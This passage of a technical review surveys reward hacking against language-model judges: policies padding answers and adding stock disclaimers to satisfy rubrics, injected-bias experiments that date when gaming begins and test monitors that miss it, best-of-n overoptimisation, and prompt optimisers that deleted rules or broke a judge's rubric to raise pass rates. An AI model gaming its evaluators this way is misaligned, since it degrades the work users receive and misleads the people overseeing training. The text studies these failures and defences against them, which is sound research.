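A more useful test measures how often the judge accepts wrong outputs from the policy to be trained, both before and during training. Some judges do well on it. xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model built for checking answers, accepted each of the 14 flaws on at most 0.4% of problems, and the policy didn't exploit it in any run. General progress in language models doesn't guarantee such results. Of two open models from 2026 given the same audit, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B accepted stray punctuation on 85% of problems, while Qwen3.8-27B accepted each flaw on at most 1.5%. None of these experiments trained a policy larger than 14 billion parameters or used a leading commercial model as the judge, so their error rates can't be assumed to hold for such systems.

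## When the judge follows a written rubric

The judges in the maths experiments gave each answer a single verdict, which suits questions with one right answer. Requests for medical advice or explanations of scientific topics have no single right answer, so developers often write a rubric for each question and train the policy to maximise the share of criteria that the judge marks as met.

### From criteria to a reward

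Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a study from the data company Scale AI, describe the usual calculation. Each criterion has a weight w, which is positive for something the answer should do and negative for a fault. The judge decides whether each criterion applies to the answer (g = 1) or not (g = 0). Then

reward = [ sum of w × g over positive criteria + sum of |w| × (1 − g) over negative criteria ] ÷ sum of |w| over all criteria.

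The reward runs from 0 to 1, and an answer earns credit for meeting positive criteria and for avoiding faults. The table applies an invented rubric to an answer about a child's fever.

| Criterion | Weight | Judge's verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the correct dose of paracetamol | +5 | yes | 5 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | no | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | yes | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin | −4 | no | 4 |

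The answer earns 11 of 14 points, a reward of 0.79. Recommending aspirin would cut the reward to 7/14, or 0.50.

A judge that gives one overall score weighs everything at once, so a developer can't easily tell whether length or a confident tone swayed it. A rubric replaces the single judgement with narrow questions. If one criterion requires a dose, an answer that gives none should fail it, however fluent the answer is, and the developer can see which criteria the reward came from. Pombal and colleagues also found that, on IFEval, judges showed less self-preference when they checked requirements one by one than when they compared answers in pairs.

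A rubric score can still mislead if the judge passes a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or if the rubric has no criterion for something that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues tested for these two problems separately.

### Judges that pass unmet criteria

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. In each field, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, which is better but considerably more expensive to run. A reference panel of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 applied the same rubrics to the same answers, but its verdicts did not affect training.

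On the untrained model's answers, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the panel's majority on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. GPT-4o-mini agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science. Most of its errors were passing criteria that the panel rejected, which happened in 10% of all its verdicts in medicine and 20% in science.

The panel is a stronger judge, but it can still be wrong. On a separate set of answers that medical and science experts had marked criterion by criterion, its members scored between 79 and 81 on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. The stronger training judge scored 80 and the weaker one 75 to 76. A developer who saw only this gap of about five points would hardly expect the two judges to affect training so differently.

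To measure those effects, the researchers compared each judge's verdicts on 300 test questions every 25 steps. They looked only at criteria that the training judge passed at this check but not at the previous one, and calculated

exploitation rate = weight of newly passed criteria that all three panel members reject ÷ weight of all newly passed criteria.

If the judge newly passes criteria worth 200 points and the whole panel rejects criteria worth 78 of those points, the rate is 39%. The measure is conservative because a criterion counts as exploited only if all three panel members reject it.

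Under the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies gave a similar result in medicine under GPT-4o-mini. With the 14- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

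The exploitation rate is a ratio, so it can rise when the policy receives more undeserved passes or when it stops receiving deserved ones. The panel's scores suggest that the loss of deserved passes contributed. In medicine under the weak judge, the panel's score for the policy's answers rose from 0.25 to 0.38 in the first 250 steps, then stalled and was 0.36 at step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36, then slipped to 0.35. Early training therefore improved the answers by the panel's standard, but most of what the judge newly rewarded later was undeserved.

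Scores on HealthBench, whose rubrics come from physicians, followed the same pattern. GPT-4.1 graded the models on 1,000 of its conversations. The medical model trained with GPT-4o-mini as its judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then fell to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain. The model trained with gpt-oss-120b as its judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that level. This check uses a different judge and different rubrics, but it is still a rubric score, so it would not detect any fault that rubrics tend to leave out.

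Mahmoud and colleagues also sorted all 53,447 undeserved passes by cause. In 36.0%, the judge passed an answer that met only part of a criterion. For example, one medical criterion requires an answer to state that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy and that this dilutes the blood, and a judge might pass an answer that makes only one of these points. In another 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer implied but never stated. In the remaining 29.4%, it accepted a related but different claim, such as a general remark about blood volume in pregnancy.

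The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was almost the same for both and barely changed during training. GPT-5.4 wrote the diagnoses and a smaller model classified them, so the exact percentages are uncertain. They are still evidence that a rubric's author could easily improve it by splitting any criterion that combines several requirements.

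### What the rubric leaves out

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the answers of the medical model trained under the strong judge with the original model's answers on 500 questions. The three panel models judged each pair of answers with and without the question's rubric. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. Both methods produced a majority winner on 432 questions, and on 304 of those the panel chose the trained model with the rubric and the original without it.

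The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The instructions for rubric-free judging told the judges to count false claims, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions may explain part of the reversal, and no physicians judged the same pairs. But language-model judges usually favour longer answers, so ordinary judging bias is unlikely to explain the preference for the shorter ones. The three judges, each from a different developer, also agreed on the direction of the changes.

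A likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly reward the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a format. Mahmoud and colleagues classified about 13,000 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to criteria of this kind and only 8.6% to those concerning errors or unwanted content. Rubric writers can list the facts a good answer should contain, but not every way an answer could be wrong, vague or padded.

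Training shifted the policy toward what that weighting favoured. The share of presence criteria that its answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for criteria about errors and unwanted content fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was for safety disclaimers, which a single stock sentence can satisfy. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When answers to the same question met more presence criteria, they also tended to contain more claims and more wrong claims, though the proportion of wrong claims hardly changed. These are correlations from one training run, and nobody has retrained the model with heavier penalties to test the explanation.

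A better judge cannot fix such an omission, because the reward depends only on the listed criteria. In the fever example, an answer that gives the dose, says when to see a doctor, uses plain language and avoids aspirin scores 14 out of 14. If it also claims that antibiotics cure viral infections, even a perfect judge would still give it 14, because no criterion mentions antibiotics.

Adding a general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" is only limited help, because a yes-or-no criterion can fail only once and errors after the first don't lower the score further. The original model met criteria of this kind only 36% of the time, so on most questions with such a criterion, the policy could add more wrong claims without lowering its score on that criterion further.

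The stronger judge reduced the damage. When GPT-5.4 judged without a rubric, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and 0.95 after training with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and 0.31 with the strong one. Even in the strong science run, the trained model won only 37.6% of the rubric-free comparisons with the original. The reversal was also milder on HealthBench questions, where overall quality fell by 0.24 points. HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to errors and unwanted content, but the model had not trained on its rubrics, so the weighting may not explain the milder result.

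### A warning signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three leading models on every criterion is too expensive for many developers. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore propose a signal that needs no outside judge, the self-internalization gap. At each check, the policy receives the rubric in its system prompt and writes ten answers to each of 300 questions. The researchers then calculate how probable the same policy finds these answers with and without the rubric in the prompt:

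gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative, because answers written with the rubric in view are less likely without it. Suppose the average is −1.3 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, which gives a gap of −0.4. If training raises the average without the rubric to −1.1, the gap shrinks to −0.2. The policy has become more likely to write the answers it would write with the rubric, even when it can't see the rubric.

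This works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. In medicine, the panel scored them 0.75 before training and 0.82 near the end. The original model scored only 0.25 without the rubric, but it could evidently meet most of the criteria once it knew them.

During training, the gap closely followed the panel's score, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 in the four main runs. Under the weak judge, the gap and the panel's score both reached their best values partway through training, while the judge's score was still rising at or near the end. Across three sizes of policy in medicine, stopping at the gap's best point lost at most 0.13% of the panel's score, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the judge's best point. These losses are small because the panel's score fell only slightly after its peak.

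The gap shows whether the policy is still moving towards the rubric, so it can't be used to find what the rubric omits. Under the strong judge, the gap kept shrinking until near the end of training, even though the rubric-free judges preferred the original model to the trained one.

### Dating the start of gaming

Other teams that trained models with rubrics have reported gaming too. Mahmoud and colleagues cite He and colleagues (2025), whose models learned to fool the judge with long evaluations of their own answers. The team then added criteria against this. Wang and colleagues list further reports from 2025 and 2026 of padding, self-praise and a flattering tone. In ordinary training runs like these, several biases act at once and true quality is unknown, so researchers can't tell when the gaming began or which bias started it.

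Wang and colleagues therefore built CHERRL, a training environment in which they add a known bias to the reward:

reward = score from an ordinary rubric judge + 0.5 × bonus.

The bonus is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if not. The four features tested were particular words, polite or reassuring closing phrases, self-praise and a rigid three-part format. The policy was Qwen3-4B, both judges were Qwen3.5-27B, and the training questions came from HealthBench or from VerInstruct, an instruction-following dataset. The score without the bonus stands in for true quality, although it also comes from a language model.

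Gaming counts as having begun when the bonus adds a noticeable amount to the average reward and the feature appears in a substantial share of the highest-scoring answers. Wang and colleagues applied 12 combinations of thresholds for these conditions and used the step that the combinations gave most often as the start of gaming. Two of the eight runs showed no gaming: closing phrases on VerInstruct and format on HealthBench. The table shows the other six and control runs with no bonus. Its last column gives the trained model's score on IFBench for the VerInstruct runs and on HealthBench for the medical runs.

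| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Gaming begins at step | Odds ratio | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | none | – | – | 33.3 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | three-part format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |
| HealthBench | none | – | – | 47.4 |
| HealthBench | closing phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
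| HealthBench | particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |

The odds ratio is the odds that an answer with a high rubric score has the feature, divided by the same odds for other answers. It covers the first 60 steps, before gaming began in any run. A value of 0.53 means that self-praise was much less common in high-scoring answers than in others. Within each dataset, gaming began earlier when the ratio was higher. The suggested reason is that training reinforces whatever high-scoring answers contain, so a feature that is more common in them spreads before the bonus for it has much effect.

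There were only six runs, and the features may also have differed in how often the policy initially produced them. Lyu and colleagues' exposure measure suggests that this frequency also matters, and Wang and colleagues suspect that two runs showed no gaming because the features were rare.

Once gaming began, the feature's prevalence grew by at least 40% within 100 steps in five of the six runs where gaming occurred. The three-part format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of answers whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to produce each feature, it managed the format in 66% of attempts and the others in at least 95%. A small policy may therefore be slow to exploit a bias because it has trouble producing the feature the judge favours. That difficulty would offer less protection with a more capable policy.

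All six gamed models did worse on their benchmark than the matching model trained without a bonus. Gaming on VerInstruct left the policy worse than no training, as did self-praise on HealthBench. The untrained model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench. Some of the damage did not appear on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark that also uses a language-model judge. The model that had learned self-praise on VerInstruct scored 10.5 there, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the one trained without a bonus. Wang and colleagues suggest that the Arena-Hard judge shares some of the preferences the policy had learned to satisfy.

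The study also tested whether a monitor could tell when gaming began from the training logs alone, without seeing the score that leaves out the bonus. An agent that compared answers from different steps and ran its own statistics was off by an average of 20 steps across the six runs. A simpler monitor that judged each sampled step separately missed the gaming in three of the runs.

### Dropping criteria at random

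*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tries to make gaming less rewarding by changing the rubric at every step. It removes a random share of the criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from those that remain. Within a step, all answers to the same question are scored on the same criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The idea is that an answer template that satisfies "is well organised" earns nothing extra when that criterion is missing, while an answer that is better in many respects still scores well.

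Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge to check the results. They tested the medical models on the hard part of HealthBench and the science models on ResearchQA, a benchmark of scholarly questions. Without dropout, the stronger judge's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical model peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. The table gives the stronger judge's average score over steps 400 to 600.

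| Policy | Medicine, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Science, no dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the 8B model without dropout peaked at 67.5% near step 200 and lost 21.5 points by step 600. With half the criteria removed, it lost 16.4 points from its peak and finished at about 53%. Stopping the run without dropout near step 200 would therefore have helped far more than dropout did. However, a developer needs an independent signal to know when to stop, while dropout works without one and adds no judge calls.

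The medical gains are weak evidence, because every setting but one was run only once. The 4B medical model with 50% dropout was run twice, scoring 26.2 the first time, as in the table, and 23.1 the second, slightly below the model trained without dropout. Random variation between runs can therefore be as large as any of the medical gains. The 8B model's science gains of 6 to 7 points are more convincing, though they too come from single runs.

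Dropping too many criteria also lowers scores. With 60% dropped, the 8B medical model averaged 27.7, half a point below the model without dropout, perhaps because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

Rubrics often state the same requirement several times, which makes dropout less effective. If three criteria reward a tidy structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are absent in only one step out of eight. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and dropped each group as a unit. This raised late scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points over ordinary dropout. The largest gain is again doubtful, because it came from the 4B medical model's second runs. In the first runs, ordinary dropout scored higher than the grouped version, 26.2 to 25.1.

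### Repairing rubrics before training

Dropout only removes criteria, so it can't fix a rubric that lacks one. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, RubricArmor, that looks for missing or vague criteria before training starts. A language model drafts a rubric, and an attacker model then writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion despite a serious defect. In one example, the rubric for a question about France's capital checks only that the answer names Paris, so an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks.

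The attack succeeds if the rubric judge gives the answer full marks and a separate quality judge confirms the defect. Another model then revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the defective answer now loses marks and a reviewing model confirms that the other valid criteria remain. Each criterion must also check a single requirement, which should reduce the partial matches that were so common in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

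Yang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one is known to be better, counting how often the rubric gave that answer the higher score. Averaged over nine test sets, accuracy was 70.1% for the first drafts, 74.0% for the best competing method and 77.1% for RubricArmor. The improvement depended largely on having the attacker write deliberately bad answers. Accuracy was only 71.7% when the attacker just described possible defects, and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the drafts, averaging 4.7 criteria instead of 4.4 on one group of tests.

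The benefit varied with the model that wrote the rubrics. On the same group of tests, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with GLM-5.1, whose first drafts were already good.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small policies on 2,000 user queries and compared five ways of generating rubrics. RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 15.6% before training, 18.2% with the first-draft rubrics, 22.8% with the best competing method and 24.3% with RubricArmor. For Qwen3-4B, the win rate was 41.7% with the first drafts and 42.4% with RubricArmor, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

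The paper describes these results as indirect evidence of less gaming, because RubricArmor's lead held when the benchmarks controlled for length and style. GPT-4.1 judged all the benchmarks, so a defect it overlooks would not lower the scores. The repairs have a similar weakness, because the quality judge must recognise a defect before anyone can write a criterion against it.

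## Gaming a judge without training: selecting outputs and rewriting prompts

In the training experiments, changes to a policy's weights made it produce more of what its judge overrated. A developer can get a similar result without changing the weights, by using a judge to select a model's outputs or the instructions it receives.

### Best-of-n and rare flaws

Best-of-n returns whichever of n candidates the judge scores highest. To calculate how far this moves the output distribution, rank all the outputs a model might give to a question by the judge's score. Let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere in that range, while the best of n draws has density n uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The KL divergence from the original distribution is the average of log(n uⁿ⁻¹) under this density. The average of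 log u is −1/n, so

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This assumes that every output has its own score and a negligible probability. For models with a finite set of outputs, *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that the formula is an upper bound.

The divergence grows slowly with n, but the chance of meeting a rare output does not. If a flawed output has probability p on each draw, the chance that it appears at least once among n candidates is

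1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

which is roughly n × p while that product is small. If the judge scores the flawed output above everything else, the user receives it whenever it appears.

Wahi works through an invented case with five possible outputs. The best has a quality of 0.90, gets a score of 0.80 from the judge and appears in 16% of draws. A mediocre one (quality 0.40) scores 0.92 and appears in 3.5% of draws. A bad one (quality 0.10) scores a perfect 1.00 and appears in 0.5% of draws. The other 80% of draws produce two weaker outputs that the judge scores about right. These numbers give the following results.

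| Candidates (n) | KL bound | Chance that the bad output appears | Average judge's score | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5% | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 2.0% | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 3.9% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.7% | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 27% | 0.93 | 0.35 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 72% | 0.98 | 0.18 |

Up to n = 8, selection mostly replaces weak outputs with the best one, and quality more than doubles. Beyond that, it increasingly picks the two overrated outputs. Between n = 4 and n = 64, the KL bound grows fivefold, but the bad output becomes 14 times as likely to appear. A developer who checked the judge on 200 random outputs would have a 37% chance of never seeing the bad one.

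Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. They describe four possible patterns as n grows, in which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. Their theorem that quality changes direction at most once, whatever the relation between score and quality, is too broad. Suppose the top 0.1% of outputs by score have quality 1, the next 0.9% have quality 0, the next 9% have quality 1 and the rest have quality 0. Average quality is then 0.09 at n = 1, 0.73 at n = 25, 0.31 at n = 300 and 0.95 at n = 3,000. The theorem does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls beyond it, which is the usual worry about judges.

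Khalaf and colleagues applied small reward models, with 44 million parameters, to 12,600 stored answers for each of 800 prompts. A larger reward model supplied the true scores. In some runs the true score rose and then fell, as in the 2022 experiments on overoptimisation. The paper proposes choosing n, or a softer selection rule, so that true quality is at its peak. This requires true scores for a sample of outputs, so an independent measure is still needed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also found that accuracy on GSM8K rose and then fell with n under ordinary best-of-n, while it kept rising under a more pessimistic selection rule.

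### Judges that cannot rank similar answers

A judge can also waste most of the benefit of selection without favouring any particular flaw. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, one at a time, from 0 to 100. Three of the answers came from Llama 3.3 70B and one from a larger Llama model. The dataset already contained a quality score for each answer, which served as the reference, although Landesberg acknowledges that it is only a proxy for true quality. The main measure was

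recovery = (quality of the judge's picks − quality of random picks) ÷ (quality of the best answers − quality of random picks).

Across all the answers, GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference, a level Landesberg thinks many teams would accept. But recovery was only 21.0%. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.

The correlation was misleading because most of the variation was between prompts. Some prompts get good answers from every model and others get poor answers from all of them, and a judge whose scores capture this difference will agree fairly well with the reference. Selection depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt, where the correlation was 0.27. GPT-5 also used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of pairs, so many of the choices were random.

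Correcting the scores for leniency doesn't help, because a correction that preserves their order leaves the same answer ranked first. When Landesberg recalibrated five judges this way, their overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery hardly changed.

Asking the judge to compare answers directly had mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, it cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs contained a deliberately bad answer, which made both figures look better. When the judge compared every pair among four candidates, recovery was lower than with separate scores, falling from 26.2% to 12.3% with GPT-4.1-mini on 100 prompts and from 79.8% to 68.6% with GPT-5 on 40 prompts. Recovery seems to depend heavily on the prompts and reference scores, since GPT-5 reached 79.8% here but only 21.0% in the main test.

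Recovery also depends on the judge, ranging from 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B to 69.4% with GPT-5.2 on a shared set of 500 prompts. In a pilot closer to ordinary best-of-n, where all four answers came from the same model with the same instructions, GPT-4.1-mini recovered only 2.2%, but the pilot had just 24 prompts.

These results show that selection achieved little, but not that it made answers worse, so they aren't evidence of gaming. They do show why the judge's own scores can't measure the benefit. Best-of-n keeps the answer with the highest score, so the average score always rises, even if the scores are unrelated to quality.

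### Leaderboards as selection by people

Teams make the same kind of selection on public leaderboards when they try several versions of a system and submit the one with the highest score. If ten versions are equally good and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of one point, the best score will be about 1.5 points too high on average. A larger test set reduces this error but not the judge's biases.

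Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable check for a judge that ranks whole systems, but warns that a judge's bias can skew a leaderboard. Overall agreement also depends on which answers are in the test. Adding the deliberately bad answers to the main test raised GPT-5's overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, although GPT-5 was no better at separating similar answers. This matters for leaderboards because the top systems are usually similar.

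In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024), Xiaosen Zheng and colleagues reported that uninformative outputs that were the same for every prompt reached high win rates on judge-scored benchmarks. A leaderboard position based only on a judge's verdicts is therefore weak evidence that a system is useful. AlpacaEval's maintainers corrected for length, but length is only one feature of an answer.

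### Rewriting a prompt to please the judge

In automatic prompt optimisation, a language model called the optimiser repeatedly revises the prompt, as described earlier. In each round, it reads the outputs from a set of training cases that the judge marked as failures, then proposes an edit. The system reruns all the cases and keeps the edit only if the pass rate rises.

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several months of running such loops on contract review and code assessment. In one task, an agent read contract clauses, decided whether each broke a policy and explained why. A judge then checked whether the explanation agreed with a human reviewer's. The judge weighted certain terms heavily, and the optimiser changed the agent's prompt so that every explanation began with a set passage full of them. This produced the rise in the pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% mentioned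 earlier.

The paper gives no figure to support its claim that the agent's precision in finding defects stayed the same. The policy test sets had between 9 and 19 cases, and no single number of cases in that range could produce both percentages, so the two rates probably cover different numbers of explanations. This makes the size of the rise less certain than it looks.

Some of the failures began outside the judge. One early prototype used an optimiser to edit the prompt of a judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the entire rubric with a placeholder, the judge stopped returning usable ratings, and the surrounding software silently recorded a 3 each time. Recording a constant 3 reduced the average error against the human ratings from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system accepted the edit. In another case, a data-processing fault had labelled a contract as compliant even though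 it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, the judge counted this as an error, and the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the prompt.

A judge can seem more accurate than it is when it is tested on the small sample used to tune its prompt. One version of a judge's prompt reached 80% exact agreement with senior engineers' scores on the 15 code directories used for tuning, but only 51.9% on the full set of 54. The 51.9% doesn't measure only agreement with humans, because a model calibrated on the engineers' scores labelled the other 39 directories. The percentages correspond to 12 of 15 and 28 of 54, so the judge matched the model's labels on 16 of those 39, or 41%. Some of the drop is probably overfitting, and some may come from the model's labels.

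In the same series of tests, four attempts to reword the rubric did not improve on the original prompt. Asking the judge to give its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a difference of only five directories.

Testing on cases held back from the optimiser exposes part of this problem. On the largest set, with 100 contract cases, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the training cases and 10.5 points on 19 held-out ones. So the optimiser had not merely memorised the training cases, though the same kind of judge scored both groups.

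Wahi's paper is one practitioner's account of single runs of private systems built on one model family, and outsiders can't reproduce them. It shows that these failures can happen in working systems, but not how often they do.

There is also evidence that gains from prompt optimisation can survive a change of judge. *LLM Prompt Duel Optimizer* (2025) used Llama 3.3 both to guide the search for prompts and to score the results on MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset. Its prompts averaged 4.68, against 4.50 for a rival optimiser's. Judges from other model families then scored the same outputs against reference answers, and all of them also put its prompts ahead, so the lead didn't depend on Llama 3.3 doing the final scoring. But Llama 3.3 had scored both optimisers' prompts during their searches, so the test compares two optimised sets of prompts and doesn't show how much either improved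 on the original.

### Refining one answer over several rounds

A model can also game a judge within a single conversation. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 human-written college application essays. One copy of a model gave each essay feedback and a score out of 10, and another copy rewrote it. They repeated this for five rounds, first with GPT-3.5 and then with GPT-4. Human readers with humanities backgrounds scored all the versions using the same rubric, three readers to an essay, without seeing the earlier drafts or feedback.

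With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. The two sets of scores agreed closely only on grammar and punctuation. On depth, detail and style, the human scores either stopped rising after one round or declined later.

A fresh copy of GPT-3.5 that saw only one essay at a time gave scores close to the human ones, so using a language model to score the essays did not by itself cause the gap between judge and humans. Pan and colleagues also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and judge could see. The gap was clear when both saw the same history, whether one round or three, and statistically insignificant when one saw more than the other. They suggest that a shared history leads both copies to misread the rubric in the same way.

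A developer could expose this kind of score inflation by asking the same model to score the final draft in a new conversation. That check would have failed in Zhou's training experiments, where an untrained copy of the judge also accepted the new wrong answers.

GPT-4's scores were inflated too, but by less, and the human scores rose again in the later rounds. It is unclear whether stronger models avoid the problem. Pan, Jones and colleagues concluded in *Feedback Loops with LLMs Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* that neither scale nor better prompting prevents it, but they measured a different harm. In one test, a model that rewrote tweets to attract more engagement also made them more toxic.

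Both papers are from 2024, and nobody seems to have directly replicated the essay experiment with newer models. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* studies repeated refinement with three frontier models, but its agents get their feedback from running code, not from a judge.

### What developers can inspect and undo

The three methods leave different traces. The table adapts Wahi's comparison of them.

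| | Selection | Prompt revision | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Which candidate the user receives | Instructions, examples or stored notes | The model's weights |
| What a person can inspect | The candidates and their scores | The exact words added or removed | The weights, which are hard to interpret |
| How to reverse it | Turn selection off or replace the judge | Restore the earlier text | Restore an earlier version of the model |
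| Where a mistake appears | In answers where a flawed candidate wins | Potentially in every later answer | Potentially in every later answer |

Prompt edits are the easiest to review and reverse, but a review doesn't catch every harmful one. In about 50 rounds of Wahi's loops, six edits that a reviewing model had approved lowered the pass rate, and the system reversed them. One had cut the rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Limiting the length of edits doesn't reliably prevent harm either, because one short instruction can change every answer. A KL penalty, by contrast, limits the change in behaviour directly.

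Wahi also argues that none of the three methods is always the safest, and the five-output example supports this. When the judge overrated rare outputs, a mathematical stand-in for a limited prompt change ended with a quality of 0.60, while quality fell to 0.10 under selection with very large n. When the judge instead overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the same stand-in raised the judge's score but reduced quality from 0.31 to 0.04. Small changes are safe only if the judge is accurate about outputs close to the model's normal behaviour.

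Developers often combine the methods, which multiplies their effects. If a prompt edit raises the probability of a flaw that the judge overrates from 0.5% to 5%, best-of-4 returns the flaw in 18.5% of answers instead of 2.0%. If the developer then trains the model on the selected answers, the model can learn the flaw, and restoring the old prompt will no longer remove it.

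## Combining several judges

A flawed output can win under a single judge that overrates it, but other judges that make different mistakes should mark it down. The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the arithmetic for juries in 1785. If each judge is right on 80% of outputs and the judges err independently, a majority vote is right 90% of the time with three judges and 98% with nine. If all nine make the same mistakes, the vote is still right only 80% of the time. A panel's value therefore depends on how much its members' mistakes overlap and, under optimisation, on whether the policy can find outputs that all of them overrate.

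### Early results with panels and reward models

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga et al. (2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with a panel of three smaller models from different companies (Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5). On three question-answering datasets, the judges saw a reference answer and voted on whether the system's answer matched it. The panel agreed with human raters more than GPT-4 did on all three, with Cohen's kappa of 0.76, 0.91 and 0.87, against 0.63, 0.84 and 0.83. Its rankings of systems were also closer to those of Chatbot Arena voters, with a correlation of 0.92, against 0.82 for GPT-4 and 0.88 for the panel's best members. The panel cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4.

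Much of the panel's lead over GPT-4 came from GPT-4 judging these tasks poorly. Haiku alone beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and narrowly beat the panel on one. Telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its kappa on the first dataset from 0.63 to 0.73. The panel had a clearer advantage in fairness between systems. Its errors in estimating their accuracy had a standard deviation of 2.2 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-3.5 alone.

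Verga and colleagues scored finished systems, so nothing in their tests was trying to fool the panel. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put an ensemble under pressure. They followed the 2022 overoptimisation experiments, with small proxy reward models and a larger gold one. They trained five proxies on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs they also flipped 25% of the preference labels, to imitate disagreement between human raters. They combined the five scores in three ways:

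mean: average of the scores

minimum: lowest of the scores

penalised mean: average of the scores − λ × variance of the scores

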